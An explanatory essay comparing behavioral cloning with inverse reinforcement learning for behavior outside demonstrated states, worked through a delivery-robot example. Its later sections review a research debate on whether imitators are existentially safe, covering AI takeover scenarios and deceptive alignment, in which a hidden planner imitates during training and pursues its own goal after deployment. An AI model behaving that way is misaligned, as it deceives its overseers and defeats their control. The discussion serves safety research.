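# Cloned Policies and Inferred Rewards Outside the Demonstrated States

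## Two ways to learn from demonstrations

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a machine on recordings of a task done well, usually by a person. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than specifying it. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. That works well for chess, where a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. There is no equally obvious reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on robots. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot may exploit a hand-written reward in ways its designers never wanted, and that trial and error can be costly or unsafe.

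Behavioral cloning trains a model on recordings of a person to predict what the person does in each situation, and the machine then does whatever the model predicts. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the recordings to look for a goal, in the form of a reward function, that would explain the person's actions, and the machine then pursues that goal. Cloning is the older method. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) traces it to ALVINN, a 1988 driving system that mimicked human drivers. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000. The two methods can produce the same behavior in situations the recordings cover, but they can differ greatly in other situations, and researchers disagree about which method is safer there.

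### A robot in a park

A delivery robot could learn from recordings of a person walking through a park. The person walks 100 steps along a paved path from a gate to a kiosk and never enters the lawn or flower beds beside it. At one fork, the person takes the short branch 70% of the time and the long branch 30%. The recordings include the person's position at each step and the direction of the next one, but not the person's reasons for going that way.

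Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. The *state* $s$ is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which for the robot is mostly its position. An *action* $a$ is one of the available moves, such as a step forward or to the left. The *transition model* $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. On dry pavement, a step forward nearly always moves the robot one step ahead. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in a run, here 100. Many papers instead use an infinite horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they come.

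A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. At the fork, the person's policy assigns probability 0.7 to the short branch and 0.3 to the long one. Reward covers only a single step, so planning also needs the *value* $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and the best available actions afterwards. A step that earns no reward itself can still have a high value because it leads toward the kiosk.

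*Occupancy* measures where a policy spends its time. In the discounted version that Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use, the occupancy of a state and action is

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

With a fixed horizon, the occupancy of a state-action pair can be defined as the expected share of the $T$ steps that the policy spends in it. The policy's expected total reward is then the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward, multiplied by a constant. Two policies with the same occupancies therefore earn the same expected total under any reward function, including one that nobody has written down.

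The *demonstrated states* are those the person visited often enough for the data to show what the person does there. Every other state is *off-distribution*. In the park, the path is demonstrated, and the lawn and flower beds, where the person's policy has zero occupancy, are off-distribution.

### Copying the actions

Write the recordings as $N$ pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, each a state and the action the person took in it. Cloning picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability:

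$$\pi_{\text{clone}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Cloning a policy is ordinary supervised learning, like training a classifier to label photographs, with states in place of photographs and actions in place of labels. If the policy can take any form, the best one chooses each action in a given state as often as the demonstrator did there. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, expresses the same aim as minimizing a distance between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the policy's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

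Cloning needs no reward, no transition model and no access to the park. Rawat and Rust point out that it also needs no assumption that the person's actions are optimal. But the sum includes only recorded states, and none of them are on the lawn, so two policies that agree on the path and do opposite things on the lawn get the same score. What a cloned policy does on the lawn depends on how the neural network (or whatever function the engineers chose) extrapolates from the path. The result may be sensible, but the objective doesn't ensure that it is.

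Sun and van der Schaar describe the pretraining of large language models as behavioral cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

### Inferring the reward

IRL starts from the same pairs and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function implies no particular behavior without an assumption about how a person with that reward chooses. Suppose the robot's designers see the person stay on the pavement. If they assume that people do what is best by their own standards, they can conclude that leaving the pavement was worth no more to this person than staying on it, but if they assume that habit alone explains the walk, they can conclude nothing about the reward from the same recordings.

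Lazzati and Metelli call this link between reward and policy the "model of behavior" and describe three common ones. In the strictest, the person always takes an action of the highest value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) cautions that this can be too restrictive for real behavior, which includes suboptimal actions. A looser and very popular model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the person chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, $\beta$:

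$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$. (Lazzati and Metelli write the formula with a temperature, which is $1/\beta$.) Their remaining model, soft optimality, has the same exponential form, but its value also counts the randomness of the person's later choices as a benefit.

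Economists also use this formula, which they call multinomial logit, and Rawat and Rust show how closely the two literatures match. Economists take it to mean that the person always chooses the best action, and that the choices look random only because the observer cannot see some of the factors that affect them.

With a choice model in hand, IRL can become a fitting problem. Each candidate reward $r$ implies values, the values imply a policy $\pi_r$, and the fit searches for the reward whose policy makes the recorded actions most probable:

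$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_r(a_i \mid s_i).$$

This is the same score that cloning uses. Cloning searches over policies directly, while IRL searches over rewards and derives a policy from each through the choice model. If the reward can take any value at every state and action, IRL can match any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, because some reward produces that policy under the Boltzmann formula. A good fit on the demonstrated path therefore doesn't distinguish IRL from cloning. IRL also provides a reward function, which designers can apply to states where no demonstrations were recorded.

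Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection. IRL might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that also applies to streets the expert never drove.

Fitting the reward takes a lot of computation, because every change to it means solving the decision process again. Gammelli and colleagues outline a procedure that alternates between adjusting the reward and retraining the policy to maximize it, until the process settles. Murphy describes a variant that applies the exponential rule to whole trajectories instead of single actions. Its normalizing constant sums over every possible trajectory, so programmers have to estimate it from samples. Still, the method does scale. Rawat and Rust report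 that Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The reward covered how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of IRL in the real world.

Many reward functions explain the same demonstrations equally well, a problem called *reward ambiguity*. The *feasible set* contains all the reward functions consistent with the demonstrations under a given choice model. The demonstrations don't determine the scale of the reward either, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* resolves the scale by fixing $\beta$ at 1.

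The choice model may also be wrong for the person, which is called *misspecification*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the fit then still has a well-defined answer, but that answer might not be the person's own reward. IRL also typically assumes that the person has an accurate and complete picture of the task. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) drops this assumption to model people with limited attention.

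### Three systems that are easy to confuse

The robot's behavior on the lawn depends at least as much on what it computes after deployment as on what it learned from, but discussions often contrast "cloning" with "IRL" as if each produced one kind of machine. A *cloned policy* is a fixed function that maps a state to action probabilities, and its training data never included the lawn.

Other policies are also fixed at deployment but got their parameters through practice, in the real park or in a simulator. One way to build such a policy is to infer a reward, train on it by reinforcement learning and then freeze the result. Another is *occupancy-matching imitation*, which trains a policy by interaction until its state-action pairs occur about as often as the demonstrator's. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, does this by training a discriminator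 to tell the person's state-action pairs from the policy's, and training the policy to make the two indistinguishable. Murphy's rationale is that reward depends only on state and action, so a policy with nearly the person's occupancy collects nearly the person's long-term reward.

Apprenticeship learning, an IRL method, requires only a weaker match. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which in the park might be distance walked and time on grass. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the policy's expected feature totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the person's, then its value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the person's for any weight vector of length at most 1. This guarantee holds even when the method recovers the wrong weights, but only in the setting where the totals match.

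A policy trained on an inferred reward may learn to return to the demonstrated path from states the demonstrator never visited, because it strays into such states during training and receives less reward for straying. Once the engineers freeze the policy, the reward no longer affects it. In a state that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor training, its output is an extrapolation, as a cloned policy's would be.

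A planner instead keeps the inferred reward and a model of the environment, and uses them to compute a new plan in each state. It simulates candidate sequences of actions, adds up the reward each would earn, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then repeats the process from the resulting state. Sun and van der Schaar contrast Atari games and simple simulated locomotion, where a single pass through a trained network is often enough, with Go, where search during play was critical for beating the best humans. Of all these systems, only the planner is sure to keep optimizing in a state it has never encountered, such as the middle of the lawn, because it computes a new plan there.

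That assurance is limited because the planner optimizes the *inferred* reward, whose values on the lawn are extrapolated from the path. The planner also needs a model of the environment that is accurate on the lawn. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimization naturally exploits errors in a learned model, favoring plans that are predicted to perform well but perform poorly in reality. A model fitted on pavement might predict that wheels grip wet grass as well as asphalt, and the planner would then choose a shortcut across the grass that leaves the robot stuck. One remedy they describe is to sample several models that all fit the data and choose the plan with the best average result, so that no single model's error determines the choice.

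The term *reward-derived policy* covers any policy obtained from an inferred reward, including both a frozen policy trained beforehand by reinforcement learning and a planner that uses the reward to choose actions on the spot. A chatbot can combine features of both. Sun and van der Schaar count reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of IRL, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the chatbot against it. The resulting chatbot is a frozen policy. If the developers also use the reward model during deployment to score several draft answers and discard the weak ones, the system becomes more like a planner.

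### How a robot leaves the demonstrated states

The robot's own error can take it outside the demonstrated states. For example, it turns a little early at a bend and ends up with a wheel on the grass, a situation the recordings don't cover. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between training data and deployment covariate shift. Small errors can grow as each one leads to less familiar states (*compounding error*).

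Outside disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a loose dog or a shove from a passer-by, can also take a robot outside the demonstrated states. An exercise in the same textbook has a drone flying through a storm on a grid. At each move, the wind may send the drone in a random direction regardless of the command. This is most likely at the eye of the storm and becomes less likely with distance from it. More accurate copying would make the robot's own errors rarer, but it would not prevent outside disturbances.

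The environment itself can also change. The park's managers may dig up the path, or the engineers may have trained the robot in a simulator that differs from the real park. Lazzati and Metelli study a version of this case in which the states and actions stay the same, but the starting state, transition model and discount factor may all be new, and there may also be a limit on some cost. An action that worked on the old path may then have a different effect, even in a familiar state. After an error or a gust, by contrast, only the robot's position is new, and the task and the physics are the same as when the person walked through the park. Those two cases therefore give a cleaner comparison between copying a person and inferring what the person wanted.

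## The case for inferring the goal

When the delivery robot rolls a wheel onto the grass, it has no recorded action to copy. But the recordings may still show where the person was heading and what they avoided, and a robot that had inferred this could plan its way back to the path. Supporters of IRL think the same holds for tasks in general. Their argument starts from what a reward function is, and its main support is the way cloned policies fail.

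### Reward as a description of the task

Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the same words and described the idea as an assumption underlying the whole field of reinforcement learning. They also ran experiments that show what inferring the reward can save.

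Abbeel and Ng first tested their IRL algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. The reward depended only on the region, and about nine regions in ten had none. The goal was a list of 64 numbers, most of them zero, while a policy had to specify an action for each of 16,384 cells. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They compared the algorithm with a simple imitator, which repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and acted at random everywhere else. They also tried two regional imitators, one that used the same mix of actions throughout a region and one that used the same single action. The IRL algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the imitators needed. The two regional imitators never reached the expert's level, because the right direction varies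 within a region.

Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, their algorithm comes within $\Delta$ of the expert's value with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided it has

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\Delta(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The number of states does not appear in the formula. A park with ten times as many positions needs no more demonstrations, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the same features still describe what the person cares about.

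The grid favored IRL in several ways. The true reward was a weighted sum of the features given to the algorithm, which was also given the exact probability of every move's outcome. The simplest imitator acted at random in unfamiliar cells, where a neural network would extrapolate from nearby ones. The experiment shows how much a compact reward helps once the designers have chosen the right features, but it is weaker evidence of how a modern clone would have done.

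Transfer matters most when situations never repeat exactly. Abbeel and Ng point out that following an expert's recorded trajectory would not work in highway driving because the traffic is different each time. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm inferred reward weights for 15 features, such as the current lane and the distance to the nearest car. For a careful driver, it gave collisions a weight of −0.077. For a driver who tried to hit other cars, the weight was +0.234, and the learned policy spent 13% of its time in collisions, compared with 12% for the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng could judge the match only by eye and by statistics like these, because there was no true reward to compare against.

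A reward can also carry over to a different body. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) mentions a robot arm that learns from a human hand. The arm may not be able to copy the hand's movements, but it can still pursue the same result.

### How a clone's errors grow

ALVINN, a driving system from 1988, was an early example of the main weakness of cloning. Its creator, Dean Pomerleau, drove a vehicle while recording coarse camera images and his steering angles, then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. He noticed that a human driver never strays far from the middle of the road, and so never shows the network how to steer back from the edge. A very good driver's recordings contain even fewer recoveries, which makes the problem worse. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) lists synthetic training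 data among Pomerleau's remedies.

Bagnell describes a simpler version of the problem in a racing video game. A person drove some laps, and linear regression learned to predict the steering angle from the screen image. The resulting policy soon drove off the road because its errors compounded. It did well on the images that a human driver sees, but small steering errors took the car to where the images were different. Overfitting wasn't the cause, since the policy's error on images held back from training was close to its training error, and even a very large training set didn't fix the driving.

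Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the demonstrated states and its training error still applies. The chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in $T$ steps is therefore at most $T\epsilon$. After that mistake, the training error no longer limits what the clone does, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, for a total of up to $T$. The clone's expected extra cost is then at most

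$$T\epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon.$$

Doubling the length of the task quadruples this bound. In contrast, a program that labels twice as many photographs makes only about twice as many mistakes, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next.

Ross and Bagnell also showed that no bound based on $\epsilon$ alone can grow more slowly. In some tasks, the clone's first mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went, and it then does the wrong thing at every remaining step. If mistakes are rare, those steps make up about half the task on average. The clone's training error is still only $\epsilon$, because cloning measures error only in the demonstrator's states. Later results improve on the bound by measuring the training error differently.

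The walk through the park can serve as such a task. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of slipping off the path at each of its 100 steps, and that a clone that has slipped never finds its way back. The chance that it leaves the path at some point is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The expected number of steps that it spends off the path is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37.$$

If a planner has the same 1% slip rate but returns to the path within two steps, it slips about once per walk and spends about 2 steps off the path.

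| Length of walk | Chance that the clone leaves the path | Clone's steps off the path | Planner's steps off the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 18% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 2 |
| 200 | 87% | 114 | 4 |

When the walk grows from 10 steps to 20, the clone's time off the path nearly quadruples, while the planner's doubles. On longer walks, the clone's time off the path grows more slowly than the square of the walk's length, because the clone has already left the path in most of them.

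Closing this gap by copying more accurately would take a large improvement. A clone that never returns to the path would have to slip about once in 2,500 steps, instead of once in 100, to spend only 2 steps in 100 off it. But never returning is the worst case. A real clone might extrapolate sensibly and turn back, or wander back by luck, and either would reduce the 37 steps.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

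The recordings lack examples of recovery, but engineers can ask the demonstrator to supply them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method that collects these examples in rounds. In each round the current policy drives, and the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken in every state it reaches. The program records these corrections without carrying them out, adds them to the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set for the next round. If a policy keeps drifting toward the edge of the road, the data will therefore include many examples of what a person would do there.

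Bagnell reports that plain cloning failed three to four times per lap in the racing game. With the same number of examples from the teacher, DAgger quickly got close to zero failures, which plain cloning never did with any amount of data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner instead of a human expert.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that the policy's mistakes grow in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. Bagnell adds that this holds only if the supervised learning succeeds, which it may not if the collected states are too varied for one policy to handle with low error.

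The guarantee on cost also depends on how *recoverable* the task is. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states it visits itself, its total extra cost is at most $u\epsilon T$. In the park, a person at the controls could get a slipped robot back onto the path in two steps, so $u=2$ and the extra cost is at most $2 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 2$ steps. If the path ran beside a pond, however, one wrong action could put the robot in the water and end the walk, and an inferred reward wouldn't help it recover either. Then $u$ would be as large as $T$, and the bound would be quadratic again.

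The corrected clone spends no more time off the path than the planner does. A robot can therefore learn to return without anyone inferring a reward. The advantage of IRL is that correcting the policy takes less of the demonstrator's time. DAgger needs the demonstrator to label new states throughout training, which takes a lot of time and may be impractical for some tasks. With an inferred reward, the policy can practice on its own and use the reward to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

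### Practicing toward a goal

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) gives the example of a machine that learns Go from a strong player's games. If a clone gets into a losing position unlike any in those games, it has no data on what to do. An IRL method that looks for a reward based only on whether the game ends in a win will infer that the player's goal is to win. A policy that pursues this reward can then practice from unfamiliar positions until it finds moves that lead to a win. It may learn more about how to play well than the recorded games contained.

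Practicing on an inferred reward can train a network to steer back toward the situations that people usually reach. The group distinguishes this from better generalization, because techniques that help a network recognize new situations can improve a clone's responses in them but don't train it to steer back.

Go suits the argument unusually well. The rules specify exactly what each move does, practice games are easy to generate, and restricting the reward to the final result leaves the learner little to infer. The example is also a thought experiment. The group trained its own agents on recordings of people giving each other instructions in a virtual playroom, combining cloning with a form of occupancy-matching imitation that used a discriminator's judgments as the reward. Interactive training of this kind improved on cloning alone. But the discriminator's reward changes whenever the policy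 changes, so a planner couldn't use it as a fixed goal in a new environment.

Bagnell illustrates the need for planning with Crusher, an off-road robot that drove thousands of kilometers over rough terrain, usually 0.5 to 10 kilometers at a time between waypoints that people had set. He finds it hard to imagine that simple supervised learning could produce such behavior, because reaching a distant waypoint takes a long, coherent sequence of decisions. He instead suggests learning how undesirable each kind of ground is to cross and having a planner make the decisions.

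The algorithm he describes, Learning to Search, starts by assigning the same cost to all ground, so the planner's first route is a straight line to the destination. The algorithm compares this route with the one a human driver took. It raises the cost of the kinds of ground that only the planner crossed, lowers the cost of the kinds that only the driver crossed, and plans again. After many rounds, the planner's routes resemble the driver's. Because the costs depend on features such as slope and texture, the planner can also estimate the cost of ground that nobody has driven on.

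Bagnell concludes that engineers should learn cost functions and plan with them whenever they can, and learn policies directly only when planning takes too much computation. He bases this advice on his own work on robots, not on a controlled comparison.

Wu and Choudhury ran a controlled comparison on a very small task. The learner moves down a tree with seven levels and earns reward only for actions along the leftmost branch. The demonstrations show an expert going straight down that branch. On each move, the learner has a 20% chance of taking a random action instead of the one it chose, which Wu and Choudhury call "shaky hands". An extra action moves it back up one level, so it can undo a wrong turn. The chance of avoiding random actions over seven moves is $0.8^7$, or 21%, so most descents include at least one.

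The clone's training data covered only the leftmost branch and didn't show when to go back up. The IRL method had its learner practice on the tree. Between rounds, it raised the reward for the expert's actions and lowered the reward for the learner's. During practice, going back up gained value because it led to the branch where the rewards were. In results averaged over five runs, the clone could not recover after a disturbance, while a version of IRL that mixed the expert's recorded moves into its practice data got back to the expert's path and ended with higher returns. Wu and Choudhury plot the returns as curves and don't give a number for the gap.

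The two learners differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they copied actions or inferred goals. The IRL learner practiced with shaky hands, while the clone learned only from a steady-handed expert. If the clone had received the expert's corrections on the shaky tree, as in DAgger, it might also have learned to go back up. The true reward also lies entirely on the expert's branch, so a method that lowers the reward of everything else can hardly infer a misleading goal. The experiment is good evidence that practice under disturbance teaches recovery, but weaker evidence that recovery requires an inferred reward.

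### What the machine needs besides the recordings

In all these examples, the machine has a usable model of its environment or a place to practice. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was given the probability that each move would fail, a Go program has the rules, and Wu and Choudhury's learner could try the tree as often as it needed. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that practice takes a lot of computation in complex simulators and can damage the machine in the real world. The planner in the park gets back to the path in two steps only if its model correctly predicts how the wheels will move on grass.

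The inferred reward also has to be correct off the path. In the park, IRL might infer a reward that penalizes stepping from pavement onto grass but not being on grass. This fits the recordings as well as a reward that penalizes being on grass, because the person never stood on the lawn. After a slip onto the grass, a planner using the first reward would gain nothing by turning back, so it would drive straight across the lawn to the kiosk. It could spend as much of the walk off the path as the clone that never returns.

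## The case for copying the person

A planner that cuts across the lawn is planning correctly, but it has inferred a slightly wrong reward, and better planning would only help it pursue that reward more effectively. A robot that copies a person well doesn't have this problem. Most people wouldn't trample a flower bed to reach a kiosk a little sooner, so a faithful copy wouldn't either, even if nobody had thought to tell it that flower beds matter.

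Some researchers apply the same reasoning to machines far more capable than a delivery robot. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. They think all six fail and offer a short argument for the opposite conclusion.

### An ordinary person as the target

Training pushes an imitator toward behavior indistinguishable from a human's. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and Cohen and Hutter think very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A machine that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so it probably wouldn't do this.

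This reasoning doesn't apply to a machine trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible. If gaining control over people would raise its reward, training favors gaining control. An imitator's score drops when it assigns probability to actions people don't take, even effective ones. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents a serious danger and want regulators to restrict them without imposing burdensome rules on imitators.

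A copy acquires the person's limits as well as their skill. People tend to stop looking for a better route once they have found a decent one, and they rarely take drastic measures to save a few minutes. In an online discussion, Cohen said that the point of imitating humans was to get an optimizer that is weak, conservative and lazy in the way humans are. The designers don't have to list these limits or decide which ones matter. Christiano sees the same advantage in imitation in *Against mimicry*, although he rejects the approach. A machine that does only what its user would do won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would, and he considers this protection unusually simple and easy to understand.

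The argument covers only systems trained purely to imitate, not chatbots that developers later train by reinforcement learning. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that helpful and honest behavior is easy to get from today's language models because of imitation, but predicts that future AI will depend on reinforcement learning instead.

### A planner without the person's limits

People plan, so a good copy of a person may have to plan too. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that the copy's planning could be unsafe. A flexible model that favors simple explanations should learn to approximate the process behind human decisions, including planning. But the approximation won't be exact, and the error could affect whatever keeps human planning harmless. For example, a person might look only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model learns to plan the same way without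 that limit.

In the park, the person's plan ends at the kiosk. A planner with no time horizon might also care about every delivery in the years to come, and might treat the park's managers as an obstacle because they could close the path. Krueger later added that superhuman planning is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. A description of how this person delivers a parcel has to include the person's habits and sense of proportion, which a description of the best possible way to deliver it can leave out. He was quite uncertain how much this mattered. He wrote that the mistakes might be harmless, and that engineers might be able to restrict the model so that it couldn't learn to plan.

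Cohen replied that the recordings would rule out such a planner. Suppose an imitator weighs many hypotheses about the person, one of which describes a superhuman planner that would take over the world to achieve its goal. This hypothesis predicts that the person will do something like this. The person in the recordings never does, so the hypothesis loses its weight almost at once. A hypothesis with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal could last longer, but Cohen didn't consider it dangerous.

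Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of a neural network, which doesn't work through a list of hypotheses. He pictured its learning as a series of insights, mixed with memorization of the cases that don't yet fit. The network might discover planning in general first, and only later learn that people plan with restrictions and rules of thumb. Until then, it would plan without them, which would be dangerous.

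Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit the whole dataset. Even if the recorded actions happen to be the best possible ones in a few situations, a model that planned optimally there and like a human everywhere else would be needlessly complicated. They also think the objection uses "optimal" in two senses. The recordings may contain competent, sensible work, but the feared planner takes control of the world just to be sure of succeeding. No human has ever planned like that, even in the enormous effort to make smaller computer chips. If a small change would make the wrong planner explain the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably find that change.

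Krueger hasn't shown that a network would learn unlimited planning first, or that anyone would let it act before it had learned the rest. In plain cloning, engineers only score the network's predictions during training, so a half-trained network can't carry out its plans. The dangerous period matters if engineers deploy the network too early or let it act while it learns.

Cohen and Hutter leave a different step unproved, because fitting the whole dataset constrains a model only in the recorded situations. Two models might both predict that an office worker will answer the next email, because neither finds a way to seize control from that desk, but behave very differently once an opportunity appears. Many unlimited planners would probably reveal themselves much earlier by using even routine emails to gain influence, but one with a reason to wait might not.

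### A planner hidden inside the copy

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) describe a system that waits until after training to pursue its own goal. They call this *deceptive alignment*. In the version for imitators that Cohen and Hutter discuss, part of the network has its own goal. Throughout training, this part predicts what a human would do and outputs that, so that training doesn't change its goal. After deployment, it stops imitating. This network would fit the recordings as well as one that only imitates, so we can't use the recordings to rule it out.

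Cohen and Hutter doubt that training would produce a hidden planner. Training selects the planner only for helping the network predict human actions. Predicting those actions doesn't require the planner to believe that the world continues after the network's next update, and without that belief it has no reason to wait. The planner also does no useful work, because another part of the network has to calculate what the human would do and the planner approves the answer every time. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this last argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

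An imitator might also need to plan in order to predict a person who is planning. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. The worry is that such reasoning would then lead to the conclusion that controlling humans is the best means to most ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that calculating a plan doesn't carry it out. A subroutine might work out which emails would get a factory built, but its output is only a set of values in memory, and Yudkowsky's argument includes no reason why the rest of the network would send the emails.

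### People in situations no one has recorded

Even a perfect copy would be only as safe as the person. Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion as Krueger and Cohen, was concerned that humans are unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The wiki page *Human safety problem* collects similar remarks. One describes humans as safe only in the sense that they have passed tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". Another suggests that human friendliness is largely a way of cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down when someone gains power over others.

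No human has ever had total control over humanity, so no recordings show what a human would do with it. This weakens the historical premise of Cohen and Hutter's argument, because an imitator that ran as thousands of fast copies might have an opportunity that the people in the data never had. Cohen thought that imitations of well-adjusted people wouldn't kill everyone, however strange their situation became. He also thought that the people in charge could control human-level imitations with rewards and punishments, as rulers have done with large populations. Dai answered that people have never found a very robust way to maintain such a power structure, and that running one could corrupt the values of those at the top.

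Dai also doubted that anyone would build an accurate copy in time. Dai expected that far more of the programs developers might produce would have human-level intelligence than would imitate humans accurately enough to be safe. An accurate copy would also need more computation and expensive data about people. A reinforcement learner can model people in only as much detail as its task requires, but an imitator has to reproduce their slips, their biases and the memories that a picture brings back, whether or not these matter for the task. A careless developer might therefore finish a dangerous agent first.

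Cohen conceded that reinforcement learning needs less data than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving. But he argued that an agent trying to take over the world would have to predict how people would respond to its strategies, so both kinds of system would use most of their resources to model people. He also thought small errors in the copied values would do little harm, since a model with no concern for human life would be a very inaccurate model of a person. Neither side had measurements to settle which approach would take fewer resources.

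### When the machine can't do what the person did

Christiano thinks the trouble starts earlier, because most machines won't be able to match a human exactly in any complex task. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person takes about 3 seconds and succeeds in 95% of attempts, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

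The engineers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but a robot that always does so never matches the person. One that always knocks them over matches the person in 5% of attempts, so by several natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is to fail every time. One such measure is the KL divergence of the robot's behavior from the person's, which is zero for a perfect match. It is $\ln(1/0.05)\approx 3$ if the robot always fails, and infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does.

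Recording a person who operates the robot by remote control, which Christiano considers for other reasons, would help with the blocks because the robot could make every recorded movement. It would help less if the robot lacked the person's judgment, since the recordings would still contain decisions it couldn't reproduce. Cohen saw less of a problem. He thought a good predictor of human actions would learn whatever it could, and that people who want the machine to succeed anyway are simply wishing for safe artificial general intelligence.

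Christiano concludes that imitation can't guarantee that a machine will never do anything its user wouldn't do, and that nobody should want this guarantee anyway. The machine's behavior will depend on how it approximates a target it can't reach. He suggests falling back on maximizing either an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. That brings back the risk of competently pursuing a wrong goal, which he would also like to avoid.

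### Asking before acting

Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate well. Whether it will do so outside the demonstrated states is the point in dispute, since a clone's training score doesn't depend on what it does there. People could easily tell a bad copy from a human, but only after it had made a mistake. For example, anyone could have told Bagnell's racing-game clone from a human driver after it left the road.

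An imitator could instead detect when it doesn't know what the person would do, and ask. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such an imitator and proved limits on how far it can depart from the person. DAgger also asks the demonstrator for help, but only after letting the policy get into trouble, and its guarantee assumes that the environment can restart after each attempt. Cohen and colleagues don't assume this, and give the example of a sales representative at a software company, who can't restart a relationship with a client after a bad email.

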